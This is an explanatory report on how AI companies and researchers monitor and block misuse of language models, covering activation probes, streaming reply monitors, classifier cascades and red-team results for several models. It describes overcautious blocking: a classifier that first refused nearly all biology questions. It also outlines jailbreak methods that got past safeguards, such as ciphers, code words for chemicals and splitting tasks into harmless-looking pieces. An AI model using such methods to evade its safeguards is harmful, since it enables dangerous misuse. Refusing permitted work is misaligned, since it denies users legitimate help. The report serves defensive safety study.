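The riddle about bottled sunshine never mentions lemonade, but a helpful answer will probably include lemons, sugar and water. A cipher hides the words of a request, but the protected model has to work out what the request means before it can answer. Its internal activity should then start to resemble the activity an undisguised request produces, even if the model also writes its reply in cipher.

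Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, looked for this change in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 openly harmful instructions, which gave them a harmless region and a harmful region in the model's internal space. They then scored each token of a reply with

r = d(harmless) − d(harmful)

where each d is the distance from the token's activations to the centre of a region, adjusted for how widely that region spreads. A token that is 3 units from the harmless centre and 5 from the harmful one scores −2. If a later token is 6 units from the harmless centre and 4 from the harmful one, the score has risen to 2.

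At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the model's activations often lay among those for harmless prompts. They drifted towards the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. In Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak, this drift happened almost immediately, while in Llama 2 it took more than 37 tokens.

TrajGuard monitors this drift by averaging the score over eight layers and several recent tokens. It raises an alarm if the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. The protected model then pauses its reply and, under a separate instruction, checks whether the request and the reply so far are safe. If it classifies them as safe, the score returns to zero and the reply continues. For 7 of the 12 kinds of attack tested, the system stopped the reply after an average of 18 to 33 tokens. It took 55 tokens for ciphers and 86 for stories nested inside one another.

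Without an added defence, cipher attacks succeeded 29% of the time on average. Llama Guard 3 stopped none of them, while TrajGuard reduced the rate to 14%. Llama Guard 3 checked only the requests in this test, so the result shows the value of looking beyond the request but not how the two systems would compare on replies. When Liu and colleagues replaced TrajGuard's judge with a guard model trained on ciphers, the rate fell to 7%. So in about half of the attacks that had got past TrajGuard, the alarm had gone off but the original judge had wrongly let them through.

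The judge was needed to limit false alarms. On a set of harmless prompts, many chosen for their alarming words, the alarm alone stopped 18.4% of replies, while the alarm and judge together stopped only 1%. Consulting the judge only after an alarm added 190 milliseconds per request, compared with 750 when the judge read the reply every 40 tokens without an alarm.

### Stopping a reply while the model writes it

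Chatbots usually display a reply as the model writes it. If an operator checks only complete replies, either every user has to wait for the full reply or some may see harmful content before the check. A streaming monitor avoids both problems by scoring the reply as it is written and stopping it when the score gets too high.

Unfinished replies are harder to judge than complete ones. "Squeeze six lemons into a jug" could begin a lemonade recipe or instructions for cleaning a kettle. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues tested a monitor trained on complete replies. It wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies when it read them whole, but 9% when it checked them as they were being written.

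Each new token also gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If that chance is 0.01% per token and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 1,000-token reply is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a monitor that can stop a reply at any token still needs a very low false-alarm rate per token.

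Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a monitor on 29,000 requests and replies with labels for individual words. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. The monitor was also trained to classify the whole reply, so that its score for each token would reflect where the reply was heading. It reached an average F1 score above 0.95 after reading, on average, the first 18% of a reply. The operator can require the monitor to flag several tokens as harmful before it stops a reply, which reduces false alarms but misses more harmful replies.

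*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises how researchers test such monitors. Researchers feed replies from public test sets through the protected model and read its activations, but people or other models, often older ones, wrote those replies. Such a test can't show how much harmful text the monitor would stop in use.

Li, Wu and colleagues built Kelp, a monitor that checks a reply as it is generated and adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token. Kelp keeps a running memory of the reply, and they trained it on the assumption that replies start harmless and stay harmful once they turn harmful. They also had ten open models answer prompts from four safety datasets, and collected 268,000 requests and replies, with most of the labels supplied by another language model. On one of the four datasets, Kelp had an F1 score of 0.85 when it gave one verdict at the end of each reply, and 0.83 when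 any single token could trigger a flag. ShieldHead, an earlier streaming monitor, scored 0.59 and 0.33.

Kelp's performance also depended on which model wrote its training replies. For Qwen3-8B, a version trained on replies from the closely related Qwen3-14B did almost as well as one trained on Qwen3-8B's own replies, but training on replies from Llama 3.1 worked noticeably worse. The 18% result may therefore be too optimistic for a model whose style differs from those in the test set. This criticism doesn't apply to TrajGuard's main results, because the protected models wrote the replies during the test.

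### Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), Anthropic tested a safeguard that reads both requests and replies. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what the safeguard should allow and forbid. A language model uses the rules to write training examples, which are then translated, paraphrased or turned into jailbreaks. One classifier reads the request, and another scores the reply after every token.

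Sharma and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack a prototype. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded when the model had only its safety training. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, so reading the reply stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the other defences.

The prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for everyday use. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate but increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

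In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included putting the reply in a cipher and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. These methods put the reply classifier at a disadvantage because it didn't read the request, which explained the code.

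### Judging the request and reply together

An exchange classifier reads the request and the reply together. Suppose a user asks the model to call lemons "suns", water "rain" and sugar "sand", and then asks for a recipe. The reply might be "Squeeze six suns into a jug of rain and stir in the sand." A classifier that reads only the reply has little basis for flagging it, but an exchange classifier also reads the instructions that explain the code.

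Cunningham and colleagues introduced this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026. Their exchange classifier first judges the request alone, then judges the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It keeps its earlier calculations, so it does not reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. They found that it needed no special training. A classifier trained on requests already blocked ciphers, and a model that reassembles a scattered question often writes it out in a form that resembles a cipher, so they reused that classifier.

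The researchers ran another red-teaming programme to compare the exchange classifier with their version of the older system, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand).

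The second rate is less than half the first, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older system, attackers would find about four vulnerabilities on average in 226,000 queries, and would find two or fewer about one time in five. The exchange classifier also took longer to break. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions from the older system, after an average of 27 hours each, and only one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. These times are the attackers' own estimates.

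Attackers can look for subtler codes, but disguises also reduce the protected model's accuracy. On the science questions described earlier, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Neither attack used a code that can be understood only by seeing the request, so the test does not measure how much accuracy attackers would lose by using such codes against an exchange classifier.

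The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older system, mainly because a larger model now read the replies.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade of two exchange classifiers. If the first check costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q of all cases, the average cost is

C = c₁ + q·c₂

In the cascade, the second check used about three times as much compute as the first and ran on about 10% of traffic. If the first check uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade averages 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, 77% of which goes to the first check. Running the second check on every request would take 3 units, so the cascade saves 57%. Passing on only 5% of traffic would save little more, since the average would still be 1.15 units. Reducing compute much further would require a first check that uses less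 of it.

The savings limit what the cascade can catch. If it flags a case only when both checks do, its recall R and false-positive rate F are

R = r₁ · r₂

F = f₁ · f₂

where r₁ and f₁ are the first check's rates on all traffic, and r₂ and f₂ are the second check's rates on the cases it receives. Since r₂ cannot be more than 1, R cannot be more than r₁.

Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. The first check sends 95% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones to the second check. The second check flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

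| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Passed to the second check | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Flagged by the second check | about 86 | about 500 |

The cascade catches about 86% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. A perfect second check would raise recall only to 95%, because the first check does not pass on the other 5% of harmful requests. If the first check misses the lemonade riddle in a cipher, the request gets through even though the second check could have solved it. An operator should therefore set the first check's threshold low, since passing on 10% of harmless requests costs money but does not block any users.

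The second check's false alarm rate, f₂, must be measured on cases that the first check has already selected, because a harmless request that looks suspicious to one classifier often looks suspicious to another. Suppose the second check would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests if it saw all traffic, and the first check passes on 10% of harmless requests. Multiplying these rates gives an overall false alarm rate of 0.01%, but if every request that the second check would wrongly flag is among those passed on, the overall rate is still 0.1%.

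In practice, the cascade seemed about as hard to break as the single exchange classifier. Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, and no participant's jailbreak got answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, with considerable effort and automated tools. A low discovery rate in a paid programme therefore doesn't show that a skilled and persistent attacker would fail.

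The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second classifier reduced compute threefold by itself, so the cascade reduced it roughly twofold.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first check with a linear activation probe, which reads every layer and produces a score after each token. The probe needs fewer than a million calculations per token, while even a small separate language model needs billions.

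The probe had to score each token, but its training labels applied to whole exchanges. For example, two replies might both begin "Squeeze six lemons into a jug", with one becoming a lemonade recipe, which the policy forbids, and the other explaining how to clean a kettle. Ordinary training would lead the probe to assign this shared opening a 50% probability of harm, although it is harmless in both replies.

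Two changes to the training helped. The first was to average the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the single odd token does not cause a flag at a threshold of 0, but sixteen tokens that each score 1 would. In use, the probe replaces this plain average with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number between tokens.

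The second change was to give more weight in training to the tokens with the highest smoothed scores. The weight of token t is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all scored tokens s in the exchange. The constant τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and was set to 1.

Suppose three tokens in a harmful exchange have smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 2. Their weights are about 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. The probe correctly detects harm at the third token, so the weighted error is only 0.18, and training does little to change the low scores for the harmless opening. With equal weights, the error would be 1.77, and training would push the probe to flag the opening too. If the exchange were harmless, the third score would be a false alarm and the weighted error would be 2.08. The weighting therefore allows scores to stay low until harm appears, but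 heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges collected from earlier red-teaming. Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when it used all layers, and results were worse with fewer. The probe did better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers in the earlier cascade and almost as well as the larger one, although it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests.

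The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining it with one of them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. In the final system, the score for a case that reaches the second check is

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe gives a score of 1 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is −0.35, so the request is not flagged at a threshold of 0. Unlike the simple cascade in the table, this method still uses the probe's score in the second stage. The probe still limits recall, because the classifier receives only the cases that the probe passes on.

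### The four systems compared

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on live traffic for a month from December 2025, and the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second check. If the probe uses almost no compute and the second check still uses 3 units, the system uses an average of 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. That is about one eighth of the earlier cascade's 1.3, which matches the reduction they report.

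The table gives cost relative to the older system.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
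| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. One discovery is too few to show that this system is harder to break than the two before it. The evidence for reading the request and reply together is stronger when we combine all three systems that do so. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems, or 0.0081 per thousand, which is less than half the older system's rate.

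The 40-fold reduction in compute given in the paper's summary compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction comes from newer models and better engineering, which would probably have lowered the older design's compute too.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% in Anthropic's 2025 paper, but the rebuilt older system's rate was already only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two exchange-classifier systems before it. Some of these refusals were presumably correct, so the figures are not false-positive rates.

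A good classifier can be ineffective if the software around it is faulty. During the red-teaming of Anthropic's first prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the reply classifier had flagged the text. An operator therefore has to test the whole system, including how quickly it stops a reply.

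### Pairing probes with Gemini

Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes for Gemini are also the first stage of a cascade, but they read only what the user sends. Long inputs were the main problem for these probes, and Kramár and colleagues largely solved it by using the highest score in a small window of tokens.

Training on long prompts is another solution. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of attacks in long prompts when trained only on short ones, and 1.3% after training on long ones. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, which made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers selected a window-based probe trained only on short prompts, which missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and had a similar overall error. Cheaper training also makes it easier to retrain the probe when attacks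 change or the company replaces the protected model.

The researchers also searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the ordinary attention probe and the best performance they thought possible. Its best design performed about as well as the selected probe.

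Smoothing a probe's scores only during use, and not during training, did not work well. A linear probe with a moving average caught 98% of attacks in long prompts, but it also flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Anthropic's final probe also uses a moving average, but it reads all layers and was trained with smoothing and weighting, so we can't infer from this result how it would perform on the same prompts.

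Kramár and colleagues pair a probe with Gemini by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini reads the requests in between and decides. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system immediately flags a plain request for lemonade that scores 0.97, sends Gemini a riddle that scores 0.6, and allows a story that scores 0.1 without Gemini reading it. Recall therefore cannot exceed the share of harmful requests that score above the lower threshold.

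Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone. Sending more than the best share made the results worse, because Gemini's wrong verdicts replaced some correct ones from the probe. A cascade could reportedly also beat Gemini alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, this implies sending Gemini only about 2% of requests, assuming they are of average length. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the large saving is much better established than the small gain in accuracy.

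The weighted error to be minimised counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This suits a service where attacks are rare, but a probe can then have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. For example, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the safeguard. For future work, they suggest probes that read the model's output. Such probes might catch some of the requests disguised as stories that the selected probe missed, because the reply may contain working instructions even when the request's purpose is hidden.

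## What do leading companies run, and how well has it held?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run cascades, in which fast checks screen the traffic and a slower model judges the cases they flag. Some of the fast checks read the protected model's internal activity. These safeguards stop most attacks in the companies' own tests, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got past both companies' cybersecurity safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it got answers to single questions within a few hours, but when the model launched it could not yet reliably complete long tasks.

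### How OpenAI screens GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, Terra, which costs less, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company guards against misuse in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. All three models learn in training to refuse harmful requests. Every conversation also goes through a cascade:

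1. Fast classifiers check whether a message concerns either subject. On Sol and Terra, some of these are activation classifiers, OpenAI's name for activation probes. All three models also have an updated version of the topic classifiers that guarded GPT-5.5. If any classifier flags the message, it goes to the second stage.
2. A guard model called the safety reasoner, which is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, works out which type of threat the reply falls under, if any. It blocks replies that OpenAI's policy treats as high-risk.

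For higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, activation classifiers can also interrupt a reply. If the model's activity suggests that it is about to write something harmful, the system stops displaying the reply while a separate check judges the content, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. TrajGuard, the research system described earlier, pauses replies similarly.

The first stage checks a message's topic rather than whether it is harmful. Under the lemonade policy, it would only check whether a message was about drinks. It would send the safety reasoner the harmless question "How do I make orange juice?" and also the bottled-sunshine riddle, which is plainly about a drink even though it never names lemonade. The safety reasoner would then have to solve the riddle. An attacker has to hide the whole subject to get past a topic check, which should be harder than hiding a harmful purpose.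 But the safety reasoner, which is slower, has to process more harmless messages.

OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests or ban it. These reviews could catch someone who splits a harmful request across several conversations.

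OpenAI worries less about a single harmful reply than about a long series of them. It argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would soon face an enormous amount of work. For example, if each step independently had a 20% chance of getting through, three steps in a row would succeed only 0.8% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the same method works at every step, so OpenAI concentrated its testing on universal jailbreaks.

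### How GPT-5.6's safeguards did in tests

OpenAI measured the recall of the whole cascade on a deliberately hard test set. The set contained borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that the company's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour missing from real traffic.

| What the system judged | Recall in biology | Recall in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
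| Requests | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If the three rows cover the same conversations, judging both requests and replies helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, the system missed 12.3% of requests and 10.3% of replies, but only 5.2% overall, so each check caught many cases that the other missed. In cybersecurity, adding the request check to the reply check raised recall by only 0.8 percentage points.

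OpenAI published no false-positive rate with these figures, so they do not show whether this cascade is better than another company's. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but can also hinder harmless users. ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, therefore let users retry a prompt with a less capable model.

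OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks that require a model to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking turned off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced Sol's accuracy, unlike the two attacks on Claude Opus 4 described earlier. With blocking turned on, Sol at first completed 10.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak. It completed none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but that result covers only one jailbreak.

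OpenAI's system did much worse in the UK institute's tests. The testing ran in rounds, in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. In every round up to the launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, some of which let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

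The testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw each classifier's verdict immediately. This let them find out why a request had failed and reword it. An ordinary attacker normally has to guess which check caught a request and why, and would probably have needed longer than a few hours.

OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute found new ones after each set of fixes and expects further testing to find similar ones. The fixes therefore seem to have stopped particular attacks without removing the weakness behind them. Four private organisations with similar access also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI addressed everything they found before launch.

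### What changed for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has the same kind of misuse cascade as GPT-5.6 Sol, including the activation classifiers that can pause a reply, and a separate monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself.

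The largest change was in Astra's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also gives results for other subjects. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts each model refused with no other safeguard running.

| Subject of the jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
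|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These figures exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI had other models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so Sol's scores were bound to be low. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so the test did not simply repeat that training.

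OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter policy to accounts that look risky. The model refuses most cybersecurity requests from these accounts that could be used for either attack or defence, and the monitors consider more context. An attacker who opens a new account would presumably start under the ordinary policy.

The added protection came with more false alarms. When OpenAI tested the models alone, Sol refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests and Astra refused 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested both models with their safeguards running. Astra's system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol's, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals.

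Jailbreak testing also went better for Astra. OpenAI tried the cybersecurity jailbreaks that people had reported for earlier models, and none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. New automated searches did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI reports no test of Astra's misuse safeguards by the UK institute, whose team broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, so it is unclear whether that team would have found Astra's harder to break.

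Later in September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. Sol refused 79.8% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, and Luna refused 87.5%.

### How Anthropic screens Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with some safeguards removed, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5, which follow the design of Constitutional Classifiers++:

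1. A probe reads the model's activations in all traffic and passes on anything suspicious.
2. A separate classifier, made from a language model, judges those cases. The system combines its verdict with the probe's.
3. If the system flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model answers instead, and the app tells the user. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who use the model through their own software get a refusal by default, but can choose to have another model answer.

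Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges about cybersecurity, versions of those exchanges altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks from an automated red-teamer. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these would allow abuse on a large scale. Other classifiers on Fable 5 cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building rival frontier models.

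Falling back to a weaker model works as a safeguard only if the weaker model is much less dangerous. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive, since a harmless user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Those turns may have been mostly reading code and setting up tools, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. Still, an attacker may get some help before being blocked.

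### How Fable 5's safeguards did in tests

Within a few hours, the UK institute's testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row with tools, but not reliably complete a long task. The institute was still improving the attack when Fable 5 launched. It warned that its methods were new to such long tasks and that the times could not be compared with those for other companies' safeguards. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.6.

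Another outside tester tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful questions about cybersecurity, and Fable 5 answered none of the questions. But the institute succeeded on the same type of question, which suggests that resistance to published jailbreaks is a poor guide to how a safeguard will do against a skilled attacker with a new one.

Anthropic also paid members of the public to attack Opus 4.8, protected by nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours, and found no universal jailbreak. Two attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks, and each needed a method made for that task. A smaller, private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants could not automate their attacks at scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which a real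 attacker might be able to do.

Anthropic's automated red-teamer had up to 400 turns to get the model through a short cyberattack task. It could split the task into smaller pieces and go back after a block. It completed 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, found one strategy that exploited a Firefox flaw despite the new safeguards. The company developed the strategy on an earlier version of the safeguards and then needed five days to adapt it.

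### Why Anthropic first blocked almost all biology

Fable 5 launched with a classifier that flagged nearly every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and that dangerous research often looks like medical research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the microbe that causes the disease. Scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

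Anthropic estimated that building and testing a narrower classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It chose to release Fable 5 early, which disadvantaged people with questions about biology but gave everyone else access sooner. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. The work had four steps:

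1. The company rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and research with both harmful and beneficial uses.

In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms, help students and support doctors with more of their work. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so most professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for their research. By then, the other model was Claude Opus 5.

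If the new classifier catches everything Anthropic still wants to block, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. But the company does not report recall for either version, so some of the reduction in fallbacks could come from harmful requests that the new classifier misses.

### What changed for Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026 with the same biology safeguards. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar cybersecurity cascade, but the probe now passes on any traffic related to cybersecurity, not just traffic that looks suspicious. This makes Anthropic's first stage more like OpenAI's topic check.

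Anthropic also changed what it blocks. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Anthropic accepts that the rule will also block some people who have good reasons to examine compiled programs.

Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive programming than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 produced working exploits in 98.0% of attempts on the Firefox test. The new classifiers reached the ceiling of Anthropic's own test of harmful cybersecurity requests, so it can no longer measure further improvement.

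Attackers had little success against Fable 5.1, the new model. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking it and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 200 questions, half of them harmful and half about dual-use subjects, which have both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful information on only two questions, both about dual-use subjects.

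Splitting up the request remained the most productive approach. In ten sessions, Trajectory Labs broke a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the whole plan. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one by using a less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, but it reports no test of this. A classifier given only harmless-looking pieces has little to flag, so a better classifier may not solve the problem.

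Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is narrower than claiming that nobody can break the safeguards. The company rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A powerful method that only experts could discover might not count as critical.

### The two designs compared

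| | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check | Topic classifiers, some of which read activations | A probe that reads activations |
| Slower check | A guard model that writes out its reasoning | A trained classifier, combined with the probe |
| After a flag is confirmed | The system blocks the reply, and users of ChatGPT and Codex can retry with a less capable model | In Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers automatically |

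OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems differ mainly in the second stage. OpenAI's safety reasoner is a deliberative safeguard that runs only on cases the fast classifiers escalate. Anthropic describes no written reasoning in its second stage, so Fable 5's cascade appears to consist of two semantic monitors. OpenAI's design should be better at applying detailed exceptions and at decoding disguises that take several steps to undo, while Anthropic's should be faster. The published tests can't confirm either advantage, because the companies used different tasks and gave their testers different access.

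Both designs raise false alarms mainly for people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as security engineers, virologists and toxicologists. Both companies offer looser safeguards to vetted users. For example, with ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. A legitimate researcher who can't get approval has to accept the blocks or use a weaker model.

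OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might also interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when the model works on its own for a long time. For Fable 5, refusal counts may leave out some false alarms. In Anthropic's tests without the app's standard instructions, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but fallback was switched on, so a request that Opus answered would presumably not count as a refusal.

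Neither company's description of these safeguards gives a false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, the share of traffic that reaches the slower check, or the delay the check adds. Anthropic had published the first-stage pass rate and the overall refusal rate for the system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI says it withheld some details because they could help attackers, but a false-positive rate would help attackers very little. Without that rate, the 85% reduction in biology fallbacks is hard to interpret, because it could mean a fall from one conversation in 100 to one in 670, or from one in 10,000 to one in 67,000.
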